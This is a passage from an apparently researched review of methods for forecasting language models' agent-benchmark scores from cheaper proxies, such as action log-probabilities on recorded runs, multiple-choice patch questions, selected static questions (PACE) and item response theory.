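$$\text{BPB} = -\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{j\in S}\log_2 p(t_j\mid t_{<j})$$

$S$ is the set of tokens in the action and $|B|$ is the action's length in bytes. The researchers write every run in the same plain-text format. They don't count tokens that only wrap a tool call, such as brackets and field names, because a base model may not know the tool-call format.

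A capable model can give the recorded action a tiny probability. On runs from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, Qwen 3.5 35B had a BPB of 0.092. At that rate, a 500-byte edit comes to 46 bits, so the model would write exactly that edit about once in 70 trillion attempts. Yet when the same model continued these runs itself, it solved 46.9% of the tasks within 32 attempts, almost certainly with different edits.

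BPB also can't show whether an edit works, since two edits may differ by one character and have nearly the same BPB although only one passes the tests. For a multiple-choice test called Patch MCQ, other language models write alternative actions for the same point in the run, and those that fail the tests become wrong options. The model under test sees the record, the successful action and three failed ones, and writes up to 1,000 tokens of reasoning. The evaluator then reads off its probabilities for the letters A to D. Models often favor one letter whatever it stands for, so each question appears four times with the options rotated, and an option's score is its average:

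$$\bar p(o)=\frac14\sum_{r=0}^{3}p\big(\ell_r(o)\mid u_r\big)$$

where $u_r$ is the question in rotation $r$ and $\ell_r(o)$ is the letter for option $o$ in that rotation. The option with the highest average counts as the model's answer.

In prefix-conditioned pass@K, the model takes over the run at the decisive step and has up to three steps to finish the job. Any edit that passes the tests counts, whether or not it resembles the recorded one:

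$$\text{pass@}K=\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}\mathbf 1\big[\text{at least one of } K \text{ continuations of run } i \text{ passes the tests}\big]$$

$I$ is the set of recorded runs, and $\mathbf 1$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

A base model needs a lot of help to produce usable actions. One wrote prose instead of acting in 48% of its outputs, and in over half of these it invented a reply from the tool or the user. Yu and colleagues added a line asking for exactly one edit and wrote the start of the tool call for the model to complete. On a small sample, starting the call raised the share of usable actions from 27% to 50%. The measurement still depends partly on how well a base model handles the format.

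### Results on ten base models

The post-trained versions of the ten base models score between 38.8% and 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified. The main results use runs from DeepSWE, a separate benchmark of original tasks in several programming languages, so the measurement and the outcome share no tasks. The table gives the Spearman correlation ρ between each measurement and the post-trained scores. Lower BPB counts as better, and K is 32.

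| Source of runs | Post-trained score on | Decisive-Action BPB | Patch MCQ | Prefix pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | SWE-bench Verified | 0.964 | 0.867 | 0.951 |
| DeepSWE | SWE-bench Multilingual | 0.976 | 0.927 | 0.945 |
| DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 0.833 | 0.796 | 0.930 |
| SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Verified | 0.915 | 0.903 | 0.906 |

Prefix pass@32 on DeepSWE runs put only two of the 45 pairs of models in the wrong order. Both pairs included Kimi K2 and a model within about 2 points of it on SWE-bench Verified. More attempts don't always help. On runs from SWE-bench Verified, ρ fell from 0.988 with 16 attempts to 0.906 with 32, because the strongest models were by then solving over 80% of the tasks and were hard to tell apart.

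Ordinary coding benchmarks did worse. HumanEval had a ρ of −0.394, so the base models that were better at writing single functions tended to become slightly worse agents. MBPP had a ρ of 0.091. One reason these correlations are low is that most current models do well on such problems. The ten models' MBPP scores all lie between 67% and 86%, and small differences in that range may reflect little more than how many similar exercises a developer put into the training data. The best of the six coding benchmarks was RepoBench, with a ρ of 0.830. It tests completing code that depends on other files in a repository.

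A more demanding test would compare Decisive-Action BPB with loss on ordinary code, which is even easier to measure and needs no recorded runs. Earlier studies found that this loss closely tracks the coding ability of base models. Yu and colleagues don't report it for these ten models, so the evidence doesn't show how much the recorded runs add.

### How much the decisive step matters

Averaging BPB over every step of the DeepSWE runs gave a ρ of 0.915, compared with 0.964 for the decisive step alone. Using only the decisive step reduced the sum of squared rank gaps from 14 to 6 and corrected the order of two pairs: DeepSeek V4 Flash and Nemotron Ultra, and Kimi K2 and Qwen 3.5 35B. The improvement is small, and with ten models the uncertainty is wide. Taking the runs from SWE-bench Verified instead of DeepSWE lowered ρ by the same amount.

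Another of the team's experiments casts more doubt on the role of the tests. For each multiple-choice question, they computed the model's BPB on each of the four options separately and counted the option with the lowest BPB as its answer. On the DeepSWE questions, the ten models picked the working edit 26.9% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing. On the SWE-bench Verified questions, the average was 36.7%. So BPB ranks the models very well even though it barely distinguishes a working edit from a failed one. It probably measures how well a model predicts competent code edits in general. If so, edits that narrowly fail the tests might rank the models almost as well, which would be easy to check.

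Decisive-Action BPB is also an average loss, so the coverage principle's warning about average losses applies to it. Models A and B from the example above would have the same BPB if all the answers were equally long. Prefix-conditioned pass@K matches the theory more closely because it counts the tasks on which a model finds a working answer within a set number of attempts.

### The same fine-tuning for three models

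The post-trained scores come from different companies, so a good score may be due to better post-training rather than a better base model. To check this, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned three base models identically on the same 16.8 billion tokens and tested them with the same harness. The measurements in the table use runs from SWE-bench Pro.

| Base model | After identical fine-tuning | Public post-trained version | BPB | Patch MCQ | Prefix pass@32 |
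|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 28.5% | 38.8% | 0.149 | 33.4% | 13.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 53.1% | 60.5% | 0.100 | 34.4% | 34.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 61.2% | 69.2% | 0.092 | 36.2% | 46.9% |

Every column puts the models in the same order. But a random order of three models would match one time in six, and with runs from DeepSWE, both BPB and Patch MCQ reversed one pair. Patch MCQ built from SWE-bench Pro runs also did much worse across all ten models, with a ρ of 0.61. The check makes it less likely that differences in post-training created the whole pattern, but it can't establish how accurate the measurements are. It also didn't include reinforcement learning, where coverage should matter most.

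### Predicting success from the pattern of probabilities

In *Agent Behavior Maps*, Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026) use recorded runs to compare models that can already act as agents. They tested 100 models with public weights, nearly all post-trained, with 0.5 to 117 billion parameters. Two of the models produced 500 runs in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. Every model then scored all 10,388 recorded actions in forward passes.

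This gives each model a list of 10,388 log-probabilities. Fujikawa and colleagues subtract the model's own average from each and treat the result as its coordinates on a map:

$$z_i=\frac{1}{\sqrt M}\left(\ell_{i,1}-\bar\ell_i,\;\dots,\;\ell_{i,M}-\bar\ell_i\right)$$

Here $\ell_{i,t}$ is model $i$'s log-probability for recorded action $t$, $\bar\ell_i$ is its average, and $M$ is the number of actions. Suppose one model's log-probabilities for three actions are −1, −3 and −2. A second model with −2, −4 and −3 assigns a lower probability to every action but has the same coordinates, because subtracting each model's average leaves 1, −1 and 0 for both before scaling. A third model with −3, −1 and −2 has the same average as the first, but it assigns higher probabilities to different actions, so the distance between those two models is 1.6.

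The researchers predicted a model's success rate from the known success rates of the other 99. One method averages the success rates of the nearest models on the map, and another fits a linear formula that predicts success rate from the map coordinates. The table gives the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual success rates. The map always comes from ALFWorld runs, although three of the four tests are in other environments.

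| Test | From model size | From average log-probability | From nearest models on the map | From linear fit to the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| TextWorld (text-based treasure hunts) | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| MiniWoB++ (simple web pages) | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.56 |

On ALFWorld, the nearest-model predictions had a typical error of 9 percentage points, compared with 12.6 for predictions from parameter count. The advantage was smaller in other environments, and on web pages parameter count predicted better. Combining parameter count with the map gave the best forecast of the average over the three other environments, with a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.72 for parameter count alone.

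The map also reflects how a model solves a task, which a score leaves out. On one ALFWorld task, Gemma 4 31B, its five nearest neighbors on the map and the five models closest to it in size all succeeded. Four of the five neighbors took the same short route as Gemma, while three of the five models of similar size took longer ones. This resemblance fades by about the thirtieth neighbor. Changing the harness also moves a model on the map. Adding two components, such as a planning step and a search through earlier steps, usually moved the model by about the sum of the shifts from adding each one alone. An evaluator could use this to estimate a model's position with an untested combination of components.

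### Whether the two studies conflict

On recorded runs, average log-probability predicted success poorly in one study (a correlation of 0.20) and extremely well in the other (ρ = 0.964). The two figures aren't quite comparable, because Fujikawa and colleagues' figure measures predictions for held-out models, which is a harder test, but that difference could not explain a gap this large.

Whether the runs succeeded probably matters more. Yu and colleagues used only successful runs, and their main result uses only the action that completed the fix. Fujikawa and colleagues had two models attempt each of 250 tasks and apparently kept all 500 runs, including any failures. One of the models, Gemma 4 E4B, is fairly small. A strong model should give a low probability to a pointless action, so a high average may partly reflect similarity to the two models that produced the runs. The full pattern avoids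 this problem because the forecaster can learn from the success rates of 99 other models which actions good agents prefer.

Post-training is another likely cause, because it shifts a model's confidence. This shift probably also distorted the rankings by plain loss on written expert solutions. Yu and colleagues tested only base models, which haven't been post-trained. Fujikawa and colleagues also scored each model in its own chat format, which adds differences that a common text format would avoid.

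Household commands may also be less informative than code. An agent looking for a mug can check the cupboard or the drawer first, and neither choice shows more skill. The hundreds of characters in a code edit have to fit the surrounding program, so predicting them well takes some understanding of it.

The results are therefore compatible, but neither study shows which of these differences explains why the results differ. Computing both quantities on the same runs, for the same base models and their post-trained versions, would do much to settle that question. Until then, a forecaster could reasonably use average loss for base models and the full pattern for post-trained ones, though the pattern also requires known scores for many other models.

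### APTBench and its faulty questions

In *APTBench*, Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) had earlier turned agent runs into questions that a base model can answer. They wanted a substitute for general benchmarks, which they had found nearly useless for predicting how well a model would perform as an agent. Six models that scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified after post-training. APTBench has 3,727 questions on software engineering and 2,255 on deep research, in which an agent searches the web and writes up an answer.

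Some questions show the first steps of a run and ask for the next command, which must match the recorded one exactly. Most questions are multiple choice. For questions about planning the next step in a bug fix, the wrong options are plans from later in the same run. For questions about installing software, a language model creates them by reordering, removing or adding steps in the project's own instructions. For bug fixes, they are edits by language models that failed to solve the problem.

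Only some of these methods guarantee that the other options are wrong. Yu and colleagues audited 1,682 of the software questions and judged 727 (43.2%) invalid, because the official answer was wrong or another option was equally good. The exact percentage is uncertain, because the audit relied on automated review, with criteria developed with the help of an AI agent, and the team was promoting a rival method. Still, some questions are plainly faulty. In one, options A and C both read "I need to run the script again", but only A counted as correct.

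The faults affected the ranking surprisingly little. Yu and colleagues ran APTBench on their own ten base models and compared the results with the post-trained models' scores on SWE-bench Verified.

| APTBench questions | Judged invalid | ρ with post-trained score |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a working bug fix | 27.2% | 0.830 |
| Planning the next step of a fix | 33.3% | 0.806 |
| Choosing a test that exposes the bug | 42.5% | 0.316 |
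| Handling an installation error | 90.5% | 0.770 |
| All software engineering | not audited in full | 0.879 |
| All deep research | not audited | 0.903 |

The questions on installation errors ranked the models fairly well, although nine in ten were invalid. A stronger model may still pick the official answer to a faulty question because it notices which options were altered. The questions on choosing a test ranked the models badly, perhaps because they were too hard. In Qin and colleagues' own results, all 14 base models scored between 21% and 29% on them, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

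The average over all software questions is 0.879, slightly above the 0.867 for Patch MCQ, whose options were carefully verified. The deep research questions, which have nothing to do with fixing code, did even better. One of APTBench's 19 component scores, the word overlap between a model's short answers to Chinese research questions and the reference answers, had a ρ of 0.988 with coding performance, higher than anything in the DeepSWE results. Some of this is luck, since the best of 19 scores on ten models will usually look good. But the results also suggest that these tests mostly measure a general quality of the base model. That may be enough for choosing between base models, but a developer who wants to know why a model is weak needs questions with correct answers.

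### Rubrics in place of tests

Medical advice and legal analysis have no software tests to check whether an answer is good. For such work, *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics, which list specific things an answer must or must not contain. Its method, RuDE, is similar to Patch MCQ except that it doesn't need agent runs. A strong model, Gemini 3 Pro, writes an answer and revises it until GPT-4.1 finds that it meets every point of the rubric. Gemini then writes a second version of about the same length that breaks one to five chosen points and meets the rest.

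One task comes from an emergency doctor who asks about new guidelines for cardiac arrest. The good answer has to say, among other things, that the recommended depth of chest compressions has not changed. The bad one might be just as fluent but recommend the wrong drug. A base model's score is the share of pairs in which it prefers the good answer:

$$S=\mathbb E\big[\mathbf 1\left(\ell(y^+\mid x)>\ell(y^-\mid x)\right)\big]$$

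where $\ell$ is the log-probability, $x$ is the request, and $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the good and the bad answer.

Li and colleagues built 28,683 pairs on medicine, law and finance, complex instructions, and creative writing. The base models' scores had a Pearson correlation of over 0.90 with their post-trained versions' results on the corresponding benchmarks. In a separate test, reinforcement learning on medical questions made the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 better than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, as RuDE had predicted. Like the NVIDIA test, this one included only three models.

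The bad answers are difficult to make. When Li and colleagues had a model rewrite only the relevant passage of a good answer, the edit was noticeable and made the bad answer too easy to spot. Two base models of very different sizes then scored 79.2% and 80.6%, too close to tell apart. Using the best and worst of 32 ordinary answers made the task too hard, and even GPT-5 picked the better of its own answers only 27.1% of the time.

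That last figure is odd, since guessing between two answers should give 50%. Seven of the 16 base models also scored below 50% on the legal and financial pairs in the main results. The scores may partly reflect whether a model can give its choice in a usable form, which would make their correlation with later performance less interesting. GPT-4.1 checks the pairs and is also the standard grader for HealthBench, the medical benchmark. If it graded both, any bias it has towards certain answers could affect both sides of the correlation. People who reviewed 100 of the pairs agreed with 92% of the labels.

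Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model may recognize a good answer without being able to write one. They regard a high score as necessary but not sufficient for good performance after post-training.

### What remains expensive

Someone has to solve each task before a model can be scored on the solution. Decisive-Action BPB requires a successful run by a strong agent, a working copy of the repository, and several rounds of tests to find the decisive step. Patch MCQ also requires failed alternatives, each of which has to go through the tests. Developers do this work once per set of tasks. After that, scoring a new model with BPB requires only forward passes.

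Prefix-conditioned pass@K always takes more computation, because every new model has to make 3,840 attempts (32 at each of 120 tasks), and each attempt has to be tested. It is also easier to get wrong. Yu and colleagues found that when the server running one model became overloaded, unanswered requests looked exactly like failed attempts. The model scored zero, then 34.7% when they ran it again.

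Relying on successful runs also limits the choice of tasks. A benchmark that no current agent can solve yields no decisive steps, so the method can't use the tasks that would reveal most about future models. People could fill this gap by recording themselves solving such tasks. Qin and colleagues did something similar by treating installation instructions written by programmers as a recorded run. Yu and colleagues used only runs by language models, and a person's commands might be harder for a model to predict, as human-written solutions often are. Recording a single run of a week-long task would also take at least a week of expert work.

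## Predicting agentic scores from cheaper benchmarks

Outside evaluators often can't get the token probabilities they need to score a closed model on written solutions or recorded runs. Ordinary benchmark scores are easier to get, because a short static test only requires sending the model questions. A forecaster can then estimate the model's agentic score from its static scores, using the relationship between the two kinds of score in other models that have both.

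### Observational scaling laws

Traditional scaling laws predict a model's performance from its training compute. This works poorly across developers because some get more capability out of the same compute than others, and many don't reveal how much they used. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) replaces compute with a few numbers calculated from benchmark scores.

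They collected 77 base models' scores on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, and applied principal component analysis. This technique finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model, then a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. The first component was roughly an average of all the benchmarks and accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. The second gave most weight to math and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming. The three components together accounted for about 97% of the variation, so they could replace a model's eight scores with little loss of information.

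To forecast the score $Y$ on another test, Ruan and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve:

$$Y = \frac{h}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad z=\beta_1S_1+\beta_2S_2+\beta_3S_3+\alpha$$

$S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$ are the model's values on the three components, $\alpha$ and the $\beta$s are fitted constants, and $h$ is the highest score the curve allows, usually 1. When $h$ is 1, the predicted score is 27% at $z = -1$, 50% at $z = 0$ and 73% at $z = 1$.

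Ruan and colleagues used simpler benchmarks to predict scores on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two early collections of agent tasks, this time for chat models instead of base models. They held out the best 10% of models (GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, only GPT-4 on AgentBoard) and fitted the curve to the rest. It predicted the held-out scores accurately, although those models scored more than 10 points higher than the others. HumanEval had a large weight in the predictions for both benchmarks.

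Results from two hidden models are weak evidence, and the relationship has since changed. HumanEval scores correlated negatively with later agentic performance among the recent base models Yu and colleagues studied, so the old weights would now mislead a forecaster.

### How PACE chooses its questions

PACE, a method that Song and colleagues published in July 2026, predicts a model's score on an agentic benchmark from its answers to about 100 static questions, instead of using whole static benchmarks. It selects a separate set of questions for each of four agentic benchmarks: GAIA, SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multimodal and SWT-Bench. The data consist of 14 models' scores on these four benchmarks and their answers to 44,238 questions from 19 static benchmarks. The models include GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2.

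A question is useful if the better agents tend to answer it correctly and the worse agents don't. Suppose five models have agentic scores of 70, 65, 60, 50 and 40. If only the top three get a question right, its Spearman correlation with the agentic scores is 0.87. If only the first, third and fifth get it right, the correlation is zero. PACE ignores the sign of the correlation, so a question that the worse agents tend to get right and the better agents get wrong also counts as useful.

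PACE draws up one list by this correlation alone. For a second list, it also considers how much each question contributes to the main patterns in the whole table of answers. It finds these patterns with a singular value decomposition, a close relative of principal component analysis, which approximates a large table by adding up a few simple patterns. Each question has a weight in each pattern, and the sum of its squared weights is its leverage. The second list ranks questions by

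$$q_i=\Big(\sum_c V_{ci}^2\Big)\,|\rho_i|$$

where $V_{ci}$ is the weight of question $i$ in pattern $c$ and $\rho_i$ is the question's correlation with the agentic scores. Leverage favors questions that reflect broad differences between the models, which are less likely to be flukes.

### From answers to a forecast

A regression then turns a model's answers into a predicted score:

$$\hat y = w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\dots+w_Cx_C$$

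Here $x_i$ is the model's score on question $i$, $C$ is the number of questions, and the weights $w_i$ come from a fit to the calibration models, whose agentic scores are already known. PACE makes one forecast from each list and takes a weighted average of the two. For the simpler task of deciding which of two models is the better agent, it fits a separate formula to the differences between their answers.

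The agentic scores are noisy because each benchmark has at most a few hundred tasks. PACE deals with this by bootstrapping. It samples the agentic tasks at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original set, so some tasks repeat and others are left out. It recomputes every model's score on this sample, repeats this 300 times, and fits the regression to all the resulting scores at once.

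Song and colleagues tested the method by holding out one model at a time. They chose the questions and fitted the weights using the other 13 models, then predicted the held-out model's score.

| Agentic benchmark | Average error | ρ | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 points | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
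| SWT-Bench | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.8 | 0.81 | 84% |

PACE's predictions have the smallest error on SWE-bench Verified but rank the models worst there, because the models' scores are close together. A rough calculation from the Pearson correlation of 0.61 suggests that guessing the average score for every model would have been off by about 2.6 points, so PACE's error of 2.1 points is only a modest improvement. On GAIA, the same guess would have been off by about 9 points, and PACE improved on it much more.

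Without bootstrapping, the average error rose to 4.6 points and ρ fell to 0.66. This effect is surprisingly large because, in least-squares regression, fitting many noisy copies of a score gives the same result as fitting their average, which is almost exactly the original score. The copies may have helped indirectly, by weakening the penalty that keeps the regression weights small. If so, a better choice of penalty would improve the predictions by about as much.

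### Comparison with running fewer agent tasks

At the prices Song and colleagues give, the 100 questions used to predict a model's SWE-bench Verified score cost about a dollar per model, compared with $595 for the full benchmark. Calibration costs more because every calibration model has to answer the whole pool of static questions, at up to $890 per model, or about $12,500 for 14 models. Running all four agentic benchmarks in full costs about $1,270 per model, so PACE would start saving money after about ten new models, assuming the calibration models' agentic scores already exist.

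Song and colleagues found that running a random subset of the agentic tasks, an obvious alternative, cost about 100 times as much as PACE for the same accuracy. Sampling theory gives a similar figure. $100 pays for 84 random tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which would estimate a 70% success rate with an average error of a little under 4 percentage points.

The subset keeps getting more accurate as it grows, while PACE's error stopped falling at about 3.3 points with 400 questions. The subset also tests the model on real agentic work, so it would show whether the model is much better or worse as an agent than its static scores suggest. A forecaster with $100 to spend on one important model might prefer the subset, while a developer who wants to compare dozens of checkpoints would prefer PACE.

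### What the chosen questions test

The selection often looks strange.

| Agentic benchmark | Largest sources of the 100 questions |
|---|---|
| GAIA | 37 from PlanBench (planning problems), 26 from IFEval (exact instructions) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 34 from VisualWebBench (images of web pages), 29 from VisualPuzzles |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 22 from PlanBench, 20 from RepoBench, 18 from InFoBench (complex instructions) |
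| SWT-Bench | 56 from PlanBench, 34 from VisualWebBench |

SWE-bench Verified consists of fixing bugs in text files, yet nearly two-thirds of the questions used to predict its scores involve images and only 7 involve writing code. According to Song and colleagues, the visual questions distinguish between the 14 models, while the coding questions don't because most of the models can already answer them.

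Visual questions may instead improve the forecast mainly by separating models that accept images from those that don't. Several of the calibration models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder, accept only text. This separation would help as long as the models that accept images are also the better agents, but the forecast would badly underestimate a text-only model that was excellent at fixing bugs. Repeating the test without the visual benchmarks would show how much the forecasts depend on them.

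A fixed set of questions is also easy to game. Song and colleagues warn that a developer who knew the 100 questions could train on them, which would raise the forecast without improving the agent. They suggest keeping the questions secret until the evaluation or choosing new ones each time.

### Thousands of questions and 14 models

With so many questions and so few models, some questions will match the agentic scores by luck. If every answer were a coin flip, 13 models could produce 8,192 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers. In 24 of these patterns, the models that answer one way all have higher agentic scores than the models that answer the other way. Among 44,238 such questions, about 130 would split the models this perfectly by chance, which is more than PACE needs.

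Real answers aren't random like coin flips, and hiding one model at a time gives some protection, since a lucky question has no special connection to the hidden model. The danger is clear with Lasso, a standard method that chooses the questions and fits the weights in one step. Its average error was within 0.5 points for models it had seen, but 5.7 points for hidden models. PACE's error rose only from 2.9 to 3.8 points, which suggests that choosing questions separately from fitting the weights helps.

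The results are still uncertain. With 14 models, a ρ of 0.67 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.9. Song and colleagues also used predictions for held-out models to tune some settings separately for each agentic benchmark, including the balance between the two lists. If the reported errors come from those same predictions, they are somewhat too low.

### General ability and training for agent work

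PACE with 25 questions had an average error of 4.0 points and a ρ of 0.83, about as good as with 100. Twenty-five questions can't measure many separate skills, which suggests that much of the forecast comes from a rough estimate of the model's general ability.

That would fit Epoch AI's finding that the median Spearman correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, and 0.68 when the two were from different categories, such as math and coding. Epoch cautions that the choice of models can inflate these figures. Models ranging from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5 will rank similarly on almost any two tests, because the newer ones are better at everything. This is less of a problem for PACE, whose models are much closer together in age. But Song and colleagues don't report how well a model's release date or its plain average on the static benchmarks would have predicted its agentic scores, and one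 of these might have done nearly as well as PACE.

The share of variation in scores that a single component explains depends on the benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, math and coding, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports only about half on a wider set of benchmarks that includes computer use and games.

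That analysis also found a weaker second component, which is more relevant to agents. Relative to their general ability, models high on this component did well at computer use and simulated office work but badly at vision and the hardest math. The five highest were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The component is only borderline statistically significant, but it matches what Anthropic was known to be working on.

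Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the dominant general component. There may be one underlying ability, so that improving it makes a model better at everything. Or there may be many unrelated abilities that developers improve at the same time because customers want all of them. The benchmark scores would look much the same either way, but the second explanation is worse for forecasting because static scores would predict agentic ones only while developers keep investing in both. A company that trained a model mostly on agent work would break the relationship. The second component is weak evidence that this already happens to some extent.

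### Forecasts for an unfamiliar family

Eleven of PACE's 14 models have a close relative in the sample, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, or MiniMax M2.1 and M2.5. When Song and colleagues held out a model, its relative usually stayed in the calibration set and could reveal how that company's models behave as agents. *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test, holding out a whole family at once.

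The 15 models included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3. The agentic test was the banking part of τ²-Bench, in which a model helps simulated customers while following the bank's rules. Each model also had seven static scores for abilities such as reasoning, finding information in long documents and judging whether its own answers were right.

| Forecast based on | ρ with banking score | Average error |
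|---|---|---|
| Average score of the other families | – | 8.5 points |
| Seven static scores | 0.42 | 6.9 |
| Ratings of the model's recorded runs | 0.69 | 4.8 |
| Static scores and ratings together | 0.78 | 4.6 |

The static scores predicted the banking scores only slightly better than guessing the average. The automated ratings of things like keeping track of the customer's situation and recovering from errors predicted them much better, but they come from the same runs as the banking scores, so they can't replace the full evaluation. They do show where the static forecast went wrong. On a 100-point scale, the three Claude models' overall ratings were 5 to 8 points higher than their static scores predicted, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was almost 14 points lower.

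Guo and colleagues then had three models continue from the same points in earlier conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro broke the bank's rules more often than GLM-5.2 or Claude Fable 5, even with an added instruction to check the requirements before acting. A model can evidently know the rules and reason well about them in a test but fail to apply them while working.

Other differences, besides hiding whole families, may also have made these forecasts worse than PACE's. Guo and colleagues used average scores on whole benchmarks instead of selected questions, and customer service may depend on different abilities from coding. Repeating PACE with whole families hidden would show how much its forecasts were helped by data from other members of the same family.

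*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) compared ten models' scores on static tests of long-text comprehension with their scores as agents. The correlations were weak overall and close to zero for coding and tool use. Rankings on *AgentVQA* (2026), a benchmark of visual understanding for agents, correlated only moderately with those on three general tests (ρ = 0.44 to 0.67). However, its spatial planning section correlated strongly with an interactive benchmark of similar skills (ρ = 0.895), so questions may predict agentic scores better when they are modeled on agents' work.

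### One harness and four benchmarks

All the agentic scores that PACE uses come from one harness, OpenHands. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* that an agent's score depends on the harness, environment, grader and computing budget as well as the model. A forecast fitted to OpenHands results therefore predicts how a model will do in OpenHands, and a company that uses another harness may see models rank differently.

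Rankings often differ even between agentic benchmarks. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) cites rank correlations from 0.32 to 0.85 among six of them. It also cites a comparison between public and hidden evaluations in which ρ was −0.13 for carrying out tasks and 0.69 for planning. The negative figure comes from only 13 entries, and its confidence interval runs from −0.64 to 0.45. A proxy that works for SWE-bench Verified therefore needs a separate check before anyone uses it for another kind of agent work.

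### Why long tasks are harder to predict

Because the chances of passing each step multiply, small score differences on short questions can become large ones on long tasks. A linear regression can't predict this relationship accurately far beyond the scores it was fitted to.

Models may also do worse on long tasks than this multiplication predicts. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose measuring the shortfall by first testing the agent on each stage of a task separately, starting from a point where the earlier stages are already complete. If $q_i$ is its chance of passing stage $i$ and $P_{\text{observed}}$ is its actual success rate on the whole task, then

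$$P_{\text{expected}}=\prod_i q_i,\qquad \Gamma=\ln\frac{P_{\text{expected}}}{P_{\text{observed}}}$$

An agent that makes each of four repairs 80% of the time should complete all four about 41% of the time. If it completes all four only 10% of the time, $\Gamma$ is 1.41, and the agent succeeds about a quarter as often as its results on the separate repairs predict.

Such shortfalls occur in ChainSWE, a benchmark cited by Peng and colleagues that arranges 304 bugs in 100 sequences. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from correct code, but 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Both figures are averages per bug, so the drop isn't just a result of needing more successes in a row. In SWE-Milestone, agents scored about 80% or more on separate stages of a software project, but the best score for working through the stages continuously was 38%. Part of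 that larger drop could arise because the chances of success at each stage multiply.

Static questions miss this kind of weakness because they never contain the model's own earlier mistakes. Two models with equal static scores could differ greatly in how well they work with code they have already damaged. PACE can reflect this difference only indirectly, through the agentic scores of its calibration models, and its four benchmarks consist of tasks that each start fresh.

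### Persistence and adaptability as possible causes

PACE looks for any question that correlates with agentic success, whatever the reason. In *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, a project presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Brown, Du Toit and colleagues started from a theory about the causes, proposing that agents need underlying abilities such as persistence, dexterity and adaptability before they can do long tasks reliably. They wrote programs that generate simple tests of each ability. Unlike PACE's questions, these tests require the model to act over several steps, but they are far shorter than most agentic tasks.

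Scores on a test of adaptability based on developmental psychology had a Pearson correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench scores, and three other tests had correlations above 0.8. One test that takes about 10 steps correlated strongly with many that take hundreds. The forecasts of SWE-bench scores were correct, but their error bars were too wide to rule out much. The test with the highest correlation out of several will also tend to look more predictive than it is.

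If adaptability is a cause of success, the relationship should hold for new model families, where a correlation without a causal basis might fail. But general ability could raise both scores and produce the same correlation. Brown and colleagues would have better evidence if models with equal general ability but different adaptability also differed on SWE-bench. A stronger test would be to train a model on adaptability tasks unrelated to code and see whether it got better at fixing bugs.

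In a more limited intervention, Guo and colleagues restored banking runs to an earlier point, corrected or damaged one part of the agent's work, such as its plan or a tool call, and let the run continue. Most of these edits did not change the average score, and one repair that led to success did not work when repeated. The experiment covered only 38 cases and changed individual steps rather than the model's abilities, so it doesn't rule out that a more adaptable model would do better over a whole run.

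## Estimating a full score from partial runs and partial data

An evaluator who needs more direct evidence than static questions provide can scale down the real evaluation by running fewer tasks, stopping runs early or testing a long task one stage at a time. These methods still need the environment and usually the grader, and most of them save less than a proxy like PACE does. Their advantage is that the model does at least part of the work that the score is meant to measure.

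### Comparing agents on different tasks

An agent's score on a few tasks depends partly on which tasks it gets. Item response theory (IRT), which comes from educational testing, corrects for this. Its simplest version gives every agent an ability $\theta$ and every task a difficulty $\beta$, and the agent's chance of success is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}$$

An agent has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty, a 73% chance when its ability is higher by 1, and an 88% chance when it is higher by 2.

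Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks are easy, with a difficulty of 0, and half are hard, with a difficulty of 2. Agent A attempts only hard tasks and solves 50% of them, so its ability is 2. Agent B attempts only easy tasks and solves 75%, which gives it an ability of 1.1. B has the higher score so far, but the formula predicts that A would solve 88% of the easy tasks and B only 29% of the hard ones. Over the whole benchmark, A should score about 69% and B about 52%.

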